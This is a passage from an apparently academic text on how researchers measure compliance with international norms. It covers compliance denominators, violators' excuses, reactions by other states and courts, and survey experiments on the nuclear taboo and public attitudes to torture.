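A compliance rate needs a denominator, the number of occasions on which someone could have broken the rule. For rare acts, counting every state in every year is misleading. Suppose that over 30 years, ten of the world's 193 governments each use a banned weapon once. That method gives 5,790 observations and a compliance rate of 99.8%. But if governments had both the weapon and a military reason to use it on only 40 occasions, the rate is 75%.

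Even a perfect compliance record may mean little if governments have had few opportunities to break the rule. If they had 20 real opportunities and never broke it, the underlying violation rate could still be as high as 14%. At that rate, 20 independent opportunities would pass without a violation about 5% of the time. Using all 5,790 observations instead of those 20 would lower the upper limit to about 0.05%, but most of this precision would come from governments that were never tempted. The problem of few opportunities also applies to nuclear weapons, which have not been used in war since 1945, and deterrence is a rival explanation for their non-use.

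Counting only real opportunities to violate a norm can miss cases where the norm works by removing them. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have to destroy their stocks, so a member that later faces an invasion may have no mines to lay. Excluding that member for lack of means would discard one of the treaty's main effects. Researchers can instead treat the decision to give up the weapon as an earlier opportunity and ask what the government gave up and why, since a state that destroyed a useful arsenal passed a harder test than one that never had any mines.

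Torture has the opposite difficulty, because a state can violate or comply with the norm every time it detains someone. Fifty reported incidents among a thousand detainees is a much higher rate than fifty among a million, but CIRI gives both countries a 0. Few governments publish reliable numbers of detainees, so researchers can seldom calculate the rate of torture per detainee.

### Obeying the law and obeying the norm

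Researchers usually score compliance with a legal rule, which may not match the norm behind it. A government under pressure to violate a norm, but unwilling to be caught breaking the law, can look for conduct that violates the norm but is still legal. The political scientist Zoltán Búzás calls this norm evasion in *Is the Good News About Law Compliance Good News About Norm Compliance?* (2018).

One of Búzás's cases is France's expulsion of Roma migrants. A government can remove people under residence rules that never mention ethnicity, and defend each removal in legal terms, while the burden falls on an ethnic group. Researchers who score such a policy against the letter of the law may count it as compliance, even though it violates the norm of racial equality.

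A state can also violate a treaty while still following the norm behind it. A member of the Mine Ban Treaty that misses its deadline for destroying its stockpiled mines has broken the law, but it may lack money and have no intention of ever using them. Researchers who want to measure a norm therefore need to write down what it requires before they read the treaty, and score conduct against both the norm and the treaty.

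## Justifications for violations and the reactions of others

A compliance score records that a government broke a rule, but not how it responded to accusations. A government that denies torturing prisoners can get the same score as one that defends torture as a legitimate tool, although only the second rejects the norm. Researchers therefore also study how violators justify their actions and whether other states accept those justifications.

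### Why an excuse counts as evidence

The political scientists Friedrich Kratochwil and John Ruggie made the classic argument in 1986 that a violation does not refute a norm in the way a counterexample can refute a scientific law. Even if half the population drove drunk, the rule against drunk driving might still be valid, depending largely on how the community judged the drivers and responded to them. *From Norm Violations to Norm Development* (Lesch 2023) describes this focus on the community's response as widely shared among scholars of norms.

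Kratochwil and Ruggie concluded that excuses, pleas for understanding and admissions of guilt may reveal more about the strength of international rules than conduct does. Conduct alone is enough to judge a rule's strength only when violations are widespread, persistent and unexcused. In one of their examples, France restricted imports after the unrest of May 1968 and asked its trading partners for "sympathy and understanding". They gave it both, although the trade rules offered no basis for the restrictions. Other scholars saw cynicism and a decline in respect for the rules. Kratochwil and Ruggie thought the exchange showed that the rules still had force, since France had asked its partners for indulgence instead of ignoring them.

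The International Court of Justice reasoned in a similar way that year in *Nicaragua v. United States*. Nicaragua had sued over American support for armed rebels and the mining of its ports, and the United States pleaded collective self-defence. The Court had to decide whether customary law, which arises from practice that states accept as law, prohibited the use of force even though states often used it. It held that practice need not be perfect, as long as states generally follow the rule and treat departures from it as breaches. It added that a state that appears to break a rule but appeals to an exception within it confirms the rule, whether or not the exception applies.

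The judges held that states' declarations that they recognise a rule do not make it customary law unless practice supports them. A justification can also change a rule if a state claims a new exception and other states accept it in principle. The Court considered whether this had happened to the rule against intervening in other countries. American officials had given political reasons for intervening, such as a country's ideology or its level of armaments, but had never claimed a legal right to intervene on those grounds, and the Court found that no such right existed. Researchers can likewise examine which justifications violators avoid, since these are also evidence of what violators think others will accept.

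Finnemore and Sikkink apply the same logic to American explanations for keeping land mines in South Korea. But governments address their excuses to an audience. American officials could have explained themselves because allies and voters took the campaign against mines seriously, even if the officials themselves thought it foolish. An excuse is therefore better evidence of what the audience believes than of what the violator believes.

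### How violators respond

Governments hide acts that they expect others to condemn, so concealment often points to a norm cascade or a later stage. But it can also have a military purpose. When the United States mined Nicaraguan ports in 1984, it gave no warning to shipping. It may have wanted to avoid condemnation or trouble in Congress, or to surprise its target. Concealment is better evidence of a norm's stage once secrecy has no military use, as when a government destroys its files after a war.

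Denying the facts also suggests a cascade or a later stage, because a government that denies torturing people concedes that its audience thinks torture is wrong. The military regime that seized power in Greece in 1967 used counter-memoranda and witnesses to dispute reports of torture before the European Commission of Human Rights. The commission established the facts and ruled against the regime in 1969, which made further denial useless. According to Lesch, Greece then renounced the European human rights convention and left the Council of Europe before it could be expelled.

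A government that claims an exception accepts the rule for other cases. Such claims can appear from late emergence onwards, as the mines in Korea show, so the breadth of the exception is better evidence of the stage than the claim itself. The United States recognised Kosovo's independence from Serbia in 2008 but insisted that Kosovo was a unique case and set no precedent. If others had accepted this, the rule protecting states' territory would have stayed intact everywhere else. An exception for any repressed people would have narrowed the rule much more.

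Violators typically redefine the act when a norm is close to internalisation. President George W. Bush repeatedly said that the United States did not torture, while American interrogators used methods including waterboarding. By then hardly any government would admit to torture, so officials argued about what the word covered. This is evidence that the ban had wide support, but officials can also weaken a ban by defining the prohibited act too narrowly.

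Opponents may openly reject a norm because it is new and few states have accepted it, or because it is old and support for it has fallen. Researchers need the norm's earlier record to tell these cases apart. For example, Japan hunted whales for decades under an exemption for scientific research, then left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and openly resumed commercial whaling. The change from claiming an exemption to rejecting the ban suggests that the norm has regressed, at least in Japan.

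Violators who give no explanation may not know of any norm that requires one. Armies laid anti-personnel mines in the Second World War without having to defend their choice of weapon, because no campaign against it existed yet. If violators of an old norm gave no explanation, their silence would suggest that the norm had died. A powerful government may also refuse to answer a particular accuser. The United States did not take part in the merits phase of Nicaragua's case at the International Court of Justice, although it had already justified its actions as self-defence.

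Changes in a government's response over time are often more informative than any single statement. In *Rhetorical Adaptation and Resistance to International Norms*, Dixon (2017) uses the term "rhetorical adaptation" to describe how governments use a norm's own content to resist pressure or make a violation look smaller. Dixon distinguishes four forms. Roughly, a government can ignore the norm (norm disregard), argue that its case falls outside it (avoidance), interpret it in a way that clears itself (interpretation), or profess support for it without changing course (signalling). Turkey's official account of the Armenian Genocide went through a series of such adaptations over six decades. A researcher who recorded only whether Turkey acknowledged the genocide would have found no change, even though the government repeatedly had to revise its arguments.

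### Disputes over application and over validity

Excuses for violating a norm often start arguments. In *Things We Lost in the Fire*, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) argue that the effect on the norm depends on what is disputed. Application disputes, over what a norm covers and requires, are normal because nobody can foresee every case when drafting a rule, and they usually make the norm more specific. Validity disputes, over whether the norm should bind anyone, tend to weaken it over time.

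Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect more disputes over how to apply vague norms than precise ones, and more over duties to act than over prohibitions. Counting disputes would therefore make the responsibility to protect look weaker than a ban on a named weapon, partly because its wording is vaguer. They expect a norm to erode when disputes shift from how it applies to whether it is valid, and also when disputes become so constant that no interpretation has time to settle. A sign of advanced erosion is that violations are common and states no longer call them violations.

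*International Norm Disputes* (2023), a book by Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and three colleagues, examines this argument in six cases. Four are recent: the torture ban, the responsibility to protect, the ban on commercial whaling, and the duty to prosecute international crimes through the International Criminal Court. The other two are privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to attack enemy trade, and the transatlantic slave trade. The book found that norms were likely to weaken when challengers attacked the validity of their core claims, but stayed robust when challengers disputed only how to apply them, provided the dispute did not become permanent.

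This result is partly true by definition. Robustness includes acceptance of the norm in argument, so a norm becomes less robust when more states reject its validity. Testing whether violations also become more common would be more informative. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since governments may feel free to attack a norm because it is already weak.

The book's explanation for why disputes turn to validity avoids this problem. In the recent cases, disputes turned to validity when challengers thought international institutions were treating them unfairly, whereas in the two historical cases the challengers' relative power mattered instead. Lesch and colleagues describe how African governments objected after the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Sudan's sitting president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2009. The Court and the UN Security Council were unresponsive,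 and the objections became more radical and spread across the continent. The UN Committee against Torture, by contrast, kept open ways for the United States to argue its case, which may be one reason the American challenge to the torture ban did not spread. The two disputes differed in many other ways, including the number of states with a grievance, so the comparison supports the explanation but does not prove it.

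Application disputes can be hard to tell from validity disputes. Lesch and colleagues warn that a government may present a fundamental challenge as a question of application, or use such questions to gradually hollow out a norm. They cite conservative American administrations that opposed reproductive rights in the language of human rights. One test is to ask what the norm would still forbid if every government adopted the violator's interpretation. If it would forbid nothing that any government wanted to do, the violator has in effect rejected the norm.

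Vague statements make this test difficult to apply. Bush said that the United States did not torture, but he did not say which treatment he considered lawful. Stimmer, in *The Politics of International Norms*, discusses the administration's position as covert exceptionalism, in which a government quietly exempts itself without proposing a new rule for everyone. A researcher who took such assurances at face value would record full support for the ban.

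### Agreement on reasons and on actions

Stimmer names four possible outcomes, in which states agree on which norm applies (the reason), on what to do (the action), on both, or on neither. The factory in the table is an invented example.

| | States agree on the action | States disagree on the action |
|---|---|---|
| **States agree on the reason** | Norm clarification: after September 2001, most states accepted self-defence as a reason for attacking Afghanistan | Norm recognition: in 2003, Security Council members all relied on Resolution 1441 but disagreed on whether it allowed an invasion of Iraq |
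| **States disagree on the reason** | Norm neglect: two states agree to close a factory on their border, one because of pollution law and the other because it loses money | Norm impasse: the United States and Russia still disagree about Kosovo's statehood and about which rule decides it |

The Afghan case shows how a successful excuse can change a norm. In 1986 the International Court of Justice had held that a state could act in self-defence against another state only if that state was substantially involved in an armed attack. The United States tried to loosen this requirement in the 1980s and 1990s, and other states objected. On 7 October 2001 the United States told the Security Council in a letter that it was acting in self-defence against al-Qaeda and the Taliban government that sheltered the group. This time most states agreed, openly or at least tacitly. The letter confirmed the ban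 on force, as the Court's reasoning implies, but the ban now covered less. Researchers who record only that a violator invoked a rule will miss changes of this kind.

Governments also drop excuses that fail. In late 2002 the Bush administration argued that it could attack Iraq to prevent terrorists from obtaining weapons of mass destruction. France and others rejected preventive self-defence as a justification, and the administration turned to Resolution 1441 instead. The abandoned argument is good evidence of where the norm's limits lay at the time.

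Stimmer argues that agreement on reasons makes an outcome more stable than agreement on actions does, because it creates an expectation that states will apply the same rule next time. If Stimmer is right, joint action by itself is a poor indicator of a shared norm, since governments can impose the same sanctions for different reasons.

### How researchers code reactions

To code third-party reactions, a researcher first lists the states and organisations that could have responded to a violation. For each one, she records whether it spoke, whether it called the act a violation, which rule it cited and what it did. Lesch mentions several types of response to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022: peace rallies, reports by advocacy groups, sanctions, a condemnation by the UN General Assembly, a fact-finding mission, and an order from the International Court of Justice to stop the military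 operation.

Condemnation is stronger evidence when the speaker names the rule and has something to lose. A rival's condemnation may reflect only the rivalry. Stimmer (2025), in *Persistence of Alternate Endings*, argues that criticism from allies hurts a government more than criticism from rivals and is more credible because it puts a valuable relationship at risk. In 2011, for example, the Arab League asked the Security Council to impose a no-fly zone over Libya, one of its own members.

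A government that imposes sanctions loses trade or influence, so sanctions usually show more commitment to a norm than a speech does. But governments can also impose them for strategic reasons. To tell the difference, researchers can compare how the same government treated a similar violation by a friendly state. A government that punishes only its rivals may be using the norm as a pretext, though choosing that pretext suggests that it expects others to care about the norm.

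Silence is the hardest reaction to code. Stimmer treats it as indecision while several interpretations compete, and as tacit approval once one interpretation is becoming dominant or has no clear rival. Stimmer reasons that states that disagree have an incentive to object before an unwelcome precedent is established. This is plausible for large states with many diplomats and a stake in the outcome, but a small state may stay silent because it fears losing aid or protection, or because the matter does not concern it.

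Abstentions raise the same problem. Stimmer counts an abstention in the Security Council as agreement. In March 2022 the General Assembly condemned Russia's invasion by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. If a researcher counts only votes in favour, 73% of the 193 members supported the resolution, but extending Stimmer's rule to the Assembly raises support to 91%. Neither figure reflects the position of India, which abstained but said that states should respect one another's territory. India accepted the norm but was unwilling to condemn a major arms supplier.

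Other evidence can help explain why a government stayed silent. If it condemned the same act when a weaker state committed it, fear is a likely explanation. If it rarely comments on the region or the subject, it may be indifferent. Approval is more likely if it voted for the violator's position elsewhere or later used the same argument itself. Without such evidence, it is better to code the silence as unknown than as support.

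Imitation is the reaction most likely to signal decline, because the imitator adds another violation. Six months after the United States and many European states recognised Kosovo, Russia recognised South Ossetia and Abkhazia, two breakaway regions of Georgia. President Dmitry Medvedev cited the regions' right to decide their own future. Very few other states followed, and many criticised the decision. One imitator with an obvious interest in the territory was weak evidence that the norm had declined. The evidence would have been much stronger if unrelated governments on several continents had begun recognising breakaway regions.

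### Rulings that change the norm

Courts and expert committees also react to violations, and Lesch argues that their rulings help determine what a norm means. The court or committee first establishes the facts and then decides whether they amount to a violation. Later judges and treaty drafters can build on its decision, so a violation may make the norm more precise.

In the Greek case, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought complaints in 1967, and the European Commission of Human Rights had to decide what torture was because human rights law did not yet define it. The Commission described torture as generally an aggravated form of inhuman treatment that has a purpose, such as obtaining information. The General Assembly drew on this wording in a 1975 declaration, and the UN Convention against Torture adopted the definition in 1984.

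Rulings do not always strengthen a norm. In 1971 British forces in Northern Ireland subjected detainees to hooding, white noise, forced standing, and deprivation of sleep and food. The European Commission of Human Rights called these "five techniques" torture in 1976. Two years later the European Court of Human Rights ruled that they were unlawful ill-treatment but did not cause enough suffering to count as torture, which left the threshold for torture less clear than before. The UN Committee against Torture later found that interrogation methods used by Israel and the United States violated the ban on torture. In 2008, after disputes with both governments, it issued a general comment reaffirming that the ban allows no exceptions.

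Lesch concludes that these institutions shaped the torture ban more than powerful states did. The wording of the 1984 convention supports this, although all four cases involved a ruling by an institution. Institutions depend on states to bring cases and cooperate, and a friendly settlement can end a case before anyone decides whether a violation occurred. A ruling shows what judges or experts think, so researchers still need to check whether governments accept it. Britain did not contest the commission's finding, but Greece left the organisation.

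### When excuses outlast the norm

The main weakness of using excuses as evidence is that hypocrisy is easy. A government can break a rule for decades and have its lawyers write a new justification each time. Lesch and Marxsen (2023), in *Norm Contestation in the Law Against War*, describe scholars who think international law always makes this possible. Martti Koskenniemi argues that a competent lawyer can defend any course of action, and Ian Hurd calls the ban on force "law that cannot be broken", because states judge for themselves when their security requires war. If they are right, we can learn almost nothing about the norm from the fact that a government has found an excuse.

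Lesch and Marxsen reply that these scholars pay too little attention to how others react. A government can always write a justification, but it cannot make other states accept it. Lesch and Marxsen add that since at least 1970, when the lawyer Thomas Franck did so, scholars have announced the death of the ban on force after major violations, while most states have continued to comply most of the time. This is a good answer to the claim that the ban is meaningless, but a weaker one to the charge of hypocrisy, because states may also refrain from using force out of caution or a lack of means.

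A violator's excuse can be strong evidence that a norm is recognised, but it may reveal little about whether the norm restrains governments or only receives lip service. As a hypothetical example, suppose violators offer an excuse in 90% of cases when a norm restrains governments, in 80% when governments only pay lip service to it, and in 10% when nobody recognises it. A researcher who considers restraint and no recognition equally likely should become 90% confident of restraint after hearing an excuse. If she instead considers restraint and lip service equally likely, the excuse should raise her confidence in restraint only from 50% to 53%.

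Private records are better for distinguishing real restraint from lip service, because officials have less reason to perform for one another. A researcher can check whether officials raised the norm when no outsider was listening and whether they changed a plan because of it. Some researchers have done this with leaked American cables on torture. Suppose such evidence turns up in 60% of cases of real restraint and 10% of cases of lip service. A researcher who was 50% confident that the restraint was real would be 86% confident after finding it. But governments usually release records decades later and choose what to release, and some officials write memos to protect themselves.

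Observers can often see early on what a violator does or gives up to support its excuse. The UN Charter requires states to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council immediately, and the International Court of Justice said that a missing report may indicate that a state did not believe its own plea. Reporting takes little effort, however, and a government makes a greater sacrifice when it gives up something useful to make its excuse credible. Britain renounced the five interrogation techniques in 1972, before either European ruling. Yet British soldiers hooded prisoners and forced them into stress positions in Iraq in 2003, so the renunciation did not permanently restrain the whole army.

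By defending mines in Korea as a special case, the United States also left itself no excuse for using anti-personnel mines elsewhere, and in 2014 it gave up doing so. The excuse then limited what American forces could do, whatever officials privately thought of the norm, until the government dropped the restriction in 2020. Recording only that the United States still had reasons for keeping mines would have missed both changes.

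## Surveys and experiments on whether people take a norm for granted

Surveys can test internalisation more directly than officials' private papers, which governments take a long time to release. People who take a norm for granted should refuse to weigh the benefits of breaking it. Most parents who are offered money for a child, for example, reject the offer whatever the amount and think less of whoever made it. Researchers can therefore raise the benefit of breaking a norm and see whether more respondents approve. If more do, at least some respondents are weighing the norm against the benefit.

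Researchers have often tested whether people take the norm against using nuclear weapons for granted. Evidence about how people reason is especially useful for this norm, because treaty records reveal little about nuclear-armed states, and deterrence rather than the norm may explain their restraint.

### Conduct, convictions and expectations

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes what people do, what they personally think is right, and what they think others do and expect of them. For Bicchieri, a social norm exists when enough members of a group prefer to follow a rule because they believe that most others follow it and think they should. Someone who would follow the rule whatever others did or thought has a moral conviction instead. A survey needs a separate question for each element, as in this invented one of defence officials.

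| What the researcher wants to know | Question |
|---|---|
| Conduct | Have you ever recommended nuclear use in a military exercise? |
| Personal conviction | Is it ever right to use nuclear weapons first? |
| Expectation about conduct | How many of your colleagues would recommend nuclear use in this crisis? |
| Expectation about approval | How many of your colleagues would think that recommendation wrong? |

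Officials may give flattering answers to the first two questions, so anonymity helps. For the last two, the researcher can compare each guess with the colleagues' actual answers, and can pay for accurate guesses. She can also describe a crisis to two groups of officials, telling one group that their colleagues approve of nuclear use and the other that they disapprove. If the two groups make different choices, the officials' restraint depends partly on what they think others expect.

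People's own convictions can differ widely from what they think others believe. If only 30% of officials think using a weapon is wrong, but nearly all believe that most of their colleagues think so, nobody may propose using it. A poll of private convictions would then suggest a weak norm, although the norm is restraining officials. The norm would also be fragile, because publishing the poll might end it. Most of the nuclear experiments ask only for the respondent's own preference, so they test conviction better than they test a norm in Bicchieri's sense.

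### Tannenwald's evidence from the archives

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a "nuclear taboo", a widespread revulsion against nuclear weapons, helps explain why no government has used them since 1945. Tannenwald studied records and recollections of American decisions in the Second World War, Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. North Vietnam and Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, although North Vietnam had nuclear-armed allies. Deterrence therefore explains American restraint in those two wars less well than it would in a direct confrontation with the Soviet Union.

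In 1945 few senior officials asked whether the United States should use the bomb at all. In March 1953, during the Korean War, President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. In Bicchieri's terms, they lacked the personal conviction that nuclear use was wrong but recognised that others expected them to avoid it, and they saw that expectation as an obstacle. By 1991, Tannenwald argues, leading officials treated nuclear use against Iraq as practically unthinkable.

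The Gulf War evidence is mixed. At the defence secretary's request, General Colin Powell, the most senior American officer, had his staff study nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops. Powell later wrote that the number of weapons required unnerved him and confirmed his doubts that they were practical. Officials who had fully internalised the nuclear taboo would not have needed the study, and Powell's stated objection was partly military.

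Some scholars call the non-use of nuclear weapons a tradition, kept up by states because of precedent and mutual restraint, rather than a taboo. Battistelli and Farruggia (2025), in *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo*, think that the two ideas are compatible and that the public's lasting aversion is what matters. The difference is important for assigning a stage, however. Leaders who follow a tradition because it serves them will reconsider it when it no longer does, which internalisation is supposed to rule out.

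### What the experiments found

Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino brought survey experiments into this debate in 2013 with *Atomic Aversion*. A representative sample of Americans read that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a site in Syria, and chose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on it. When both strikes had a 90% chance of success, about 19% preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike had only a 45% chance, about half did. The 19% is evidence of some aversion, since respondents who saw no difference between the weapons should have split evenly. But a military advantage overcame it in many people. Opponents of nuclear use mainly feared setting a precedent that other states might follow, so their objection was also about consequences.

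*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) presented a choice modelled on President Truman's in 1945. According to Stanford News (2017), a representative sample of Americans took part in July 2015. They read a news story in which Iran attacked an American warship and Congress declared war. The president could send troops to march on Tehran or drop a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city to try to end the war. The march would kill about 20,000 American soldiers. The bomb would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians in one version of the story and 2 million in another.

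Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* reports that almost half preferred the strike that killed 2 million, and 59% said they would approve if the president had already ordered it. Some respondents would therefore accept a strike they would not choose. The preference is a better measure of conviction, and the approval rate is a better guide to the political opposition a president would face. Approval was also about 59% when the strike killed 100,000. Sagan and Valentino concluded, as quoted in The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, that most of the American public "has not internalized" either the nuclear taboo or a strong norm against killing civilians. In another version, respondents could choose a peace that left Ayatollah Khamenei as Iran's spiritual leader, but more than 40% still chose to kill 100,000 Iranians, which War on the Rocks attributes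 to a hunger for vengeance.

Americans are not unusual in this respect. *Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) compared them with British, French and Israeli citizens. As Battistelli and Farruggia describe the scenario, terrorists in Libya were preparing a chemical attack that would kill about 3,000 people in the respondents' own capital. A nuclear strike on the terrorists had a 90% chance of success and a conventional strike 45%, and either would kill 2,700 people. A majority or near majority in each country would support using nuclear weapons when they were more effective. Israelis were the most willing and Britons the least, with the French and Americans in between. Support fell when more civilians would die, but Dill and colleagues found that absolute prohibitions did little to shape respondents' answers.

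The newest version of the Iran experiment varies the benefit of a nuclear strike most systematically. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, surveyed 2,957 Americans online in autumn 2024. Each read a story in which between 100 and 40,000 American soldiers would die if the ground war continued, or one that gave no number and mentioned only political tension at home. In most versions, a nuclear strike would prevent any further American deaths. Support for a strike killing 100,000 Iranians rose from 13.8% when the story gave no number to 50% when 40,000 soldiers were at risk. For a strike killing 2 million, support rose from 14.8% to 35.9%. More than a fifth chose a nuclear strike to save 100 soldiers.

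These figures set an upper limit on how many respondents could hold an absolute taboo. Anyone who would refuse whatever the consequences must also refuse when the consequences of refusing are worst, so at most about half of respondents would reject the smaller strike unconditionally. The margin of error is seven percentage points either way because each version had only about 200 respondents. The true share may be much lower, because some who refused may have objected to killing so many civilians but not to a nuclear strike on a remote base.

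The 2024 results do not show whether the norm has weakened since 2015. Support for the strike killing 2 million was lower than in Sagan and Valentino's survey, even with twice as many soldiers at risk. But Slovic and colleagues recruited equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats through an online platform, and most respondents were well educated, so the difference may come from the sample. Repeating the experiment on comparable samples is a better test. *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too*, from Peace Research Center Prague, reports a representative survey in Russia, which found that public support for nuclear strikes on NATO countries had stayed stable despite the invasion of Ukraine.

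### Moral objections alongside approval

General questions produce much stronger opposition. When Battistelli and Farruggia surveyed 802 Italians in January 2025, 81% considered nuclear weapons fundamentally different from conventional ones and their use always wrong, while 10% considered them merely more powerful and sometimes appropriate. Each option combines a view about the weapons with a view about their use, so neither fits someone who thinks nuclear weapons are different but would accept retaliation after a nuclear attack. The 81% may therefore overstate absolute opposition.

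For *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy*, Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog asked 27,250 people in 24 countries both general and specific questions in June 2023. Of the respondents, 45% strongly disagreed and 20% somewhat disagreed that nuclear use can be morally justified. Yet 53% would approve of the United States using nuclear weapons after a conventional attack on one of its allies.

Whether these answers conflict depends on who counts as believing in the taboo. The 45% who strongly disagreed and the 53% who approved could be different people, since the two figures add up to less than 100%. But if all 65% who disagreed count, and the percentages cover the same respondents, at least 18% must have both called nuclear use unjustifiable and approved of it. Sukin and colleagues also scored individuals on several questions and found that a majority in every country held both pro-nuclear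 and anti-nuclear views. Their scoring treats support for a worldwide ban and approval of retaliation after a nuclear attack as competing views, although many people would see no contradiction.

Battistelli and Farruggia explain the gap between polls and experiments by distinguishing opinions from attitudes. Ordinary polls record a detached, abstract opinion, while experiments record a more emotional attitude to a concrete threat. Both may be genuine, but the response to the concrete threat matters more for internalisation, because a norm that people drop whenever it requires sacrifice does not restrain them when it is needed.

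### Disputes over wording and realism

Critics argue that the experiments' scenarios produce the results. Benoît Pelopidas and Kjølv Egeland objected in 2023 that the results of Dill and colleagues contrast with polls finding strong opposition to nuclear use in the same countries. Tannenwald's 2021 reply to Sagan, Valentino and Press was titled *Public Support for Using Nuclear Weapons on Muslims*. The targets in these experiments were in Iran, Syria and Libya, and hostility to Iran was widespread among Americans, so some respondents may have been expressing prejudice or anger that they would not feel towards another country.

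Sagan and Valentino answer that their scenarios are realistic, because a taboo has to hold against plausible enemies to prevent nuclear use. This is a fair reply for a country whose likely wars are with disliked states, but it does not justify a general claim about what Americans would accept against any country.

The options offered also affect the answers. Slovic and colleagues later offered respondents both strikes alongside the ground war. Among those who had first seen only the strike killing 2 million, overall support for using a nuclear weapon rose when they could also choose a strike killing 100,000. The smaller strike looked acceptable next to the larger one. Among those who had first seen the smaller strike, support barely changed, from 31.6% to 32.2%.

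Information can also reduce support for nuclear use. *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support*, published by the anti-war campaign group World BEYOND War, describes a study in which vivid details of the consequences made Americans less willing to support it. The study concluded that the taboo, "if it exists, is fragile". Sensitivity to wording makes any particular percentage less reliable, but it does not support the claim that the public has internalised the norm. If people took non-use for granted, neither adding a second bomb to the list nor describing burns should change their answers much.

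A further objection is that respondents do not have to give the order or live with the result, so they may approve of things they would reject in a real crisis. Sagan, Valentino and Dill think the surveys instead understate support, because people reading a news story feel much less urgency and anger than Americans did in 1945. Another hypothetical survey cannot settle this disagreement. The experiments show that many people are willing to consider the trade, but they cannot be used to predict how many would support a strike during a war.

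### Whether officials are more restrained

Tannenwald's archival evidence concerns presidents and their advisers, so a weak taboo among voters does not directly contradict it. Defenders of the taboo can argue that it restrains leaders and institutions even if the public has never absorbed it. Logan's *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* (2025) supports part of this argument. In parallel experiments, American military officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant than the public to support nuclear use. Peace Research Center Prague's *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes* also reports substantial gaps between political elites and the public.

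However, people can be reluctant to use nuclear weapons without having internalised a norm against using them. Logan found that members of the public who knew more about nuclear weapons, or considered them more important, supported their use less. Knowledge could strengthen a moral objection, but it could just as well make people more aware of retaliation, fallout and military drawbacks. Officers who refuse for those practical reasons might change their minds if a weapon seemed to avoid these problems.

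An experiment on British parliamentarians and government employees in Britain and the United States comes closer to Bicchieri's method because it varied what participants believed about other people. In Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025), participants read about an Iranian chemical attack and learned how much of the public supported a nuclear response. Those who read that the public favoured one were significantly more willing to endorse it and more likely to think their country would carry it out. In a scenario where North Korea had already used a nuclear weapon, public support influenced only the British government employees.

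This suggests that officials' restraint depends partly on what they think voters want. It does not separate moral expectations from political calculation, since a politician may follow public opinion just to keep her seat. Still, officials who took non-use for granted should not have changed their positions after seeing a poll. The result also makes the public's weak convictions more relevant, because a leader who learned of them might feel freer to use the weapons.

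Norms also depend on how people judge other countries. According to Lawfare, between 37% and 54% of respondents in experiments in the United States and India supported nuclear use even by a foreign country. They supported strikes by allies and partners as much as strikes by their own government. This is a worse sign for the norm than if they had excused only their own government, because they might then still have condemned nuclear use by others. But none of the targets had nuclear weapons, and Sukin and colleagues cite evidence that Americans judge nuclear use by an adversary more harshly.

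### Public opinion on torture

Polls can also show a norm losing public support while the law stays in place. In Pew Research Center polls, 43% of Americans said in 2004 that torturing suspected terrorists to gain important information was often or sometimes justified, and 53% said so in 2011. The law became stricter over roughly the same period, so a researcher who looked only at statutes would have concluded that the norm was strengthening. Congress banned cruel treatment of detainees in 2005, and in 2015 it limited interrogators to methods in the army's manual.

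The polls also show how convictions can differ from expectations. Paul Gronke, Darius Rejali and colleagues found in 2010 that a majority of Americans had opposed torture throughout George W. Bush's presidency, although many politicians and journalists believed that most supported it. Officials who shared this mistaken belief could have felt less pressure to object.

Evidence of a worldwide trend is much weaker. *The Trajectory of Public Opinion about Torture*, by Moore, compared surveys from 2006 and 2008 with one that Amnesty International published in 2014. Acceptance of torture rose in 11 of the 18 countries covered by both the earlier and later surveys. Moore warns that the comparison is not scientifically sound, partly because the questions differed. If acceptance had been equally likely to rise or fall in each country, 11 or more rises would still occur about 24% of the time. Amnesty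 also found that 29% of people in Britain and 25% in Russia thought torture was sometimes necessary and acceptable. Few observers would conclude that prisoners are safer in Russia, so public acceptance is a poor substitute for evidence about institutions and conduct.

### From public support to an international norm

Surveys are most useful for telling a cascade from internalisation, and they are better at ruling internalisation out than at confirming it. If support for a violation rises with its benefits, the people surveyed do not take the norm for granted in the sense of the 1998 model. If nobody supports the violation, the benefit offered may have been too small. García Iommi's revised definition is less strict, because people can weigh a norm against other goals and still regard it as valid. On either definition, the nuclear experiments count against the claim that these publics treat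 nuclear use as unthinkable. The experiments cannot show whether a cascade has begun, because that depends on how many governments have adopted the norm and why.

The relevant beliefs are those of the people who could order, carry out or prevent the act. For nuclear use, these are leaders, their advisers and the military chain of command in the nine nuclear-armed states. Voters matter to the extent that leaders expect them to punish or reward a decision, and foreign governments matter because they can punish the state afterwards. An average across the world's population mostly reflects the beliefs of people with little influence on these decisions.

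Majority public support for a rule also does not yet make it an international norm, because a norm requires governments to expect something of one another. Sukin and colleagues found strong majorities for the treaty banning nuclear weapons in all 24 countries surveyed, but only four of them (Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa) had ratified it. In Egypt, 85% of respondents would also approve of their government building nuclear weapons. The same caution applies to polls showing support for the International Criminal Court or limits on AI, because people can want a rule without expecting their government to follow it, and without other governments noticing that they want it.

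To measure the international norm more directly, researchers could adapt Bicchieri's questions and ask officials in many foreign ministries how they would judge a first nuclear strike by an ally, and how many other governments they expect would condemn it. If most officials would condemn the strike but expected few others to, the norm would have more support than governments realised. If they all expected others to condemn it but few intended to do so themselves, the norm might not survive a violation.

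## Studies that score one norm on several indicators

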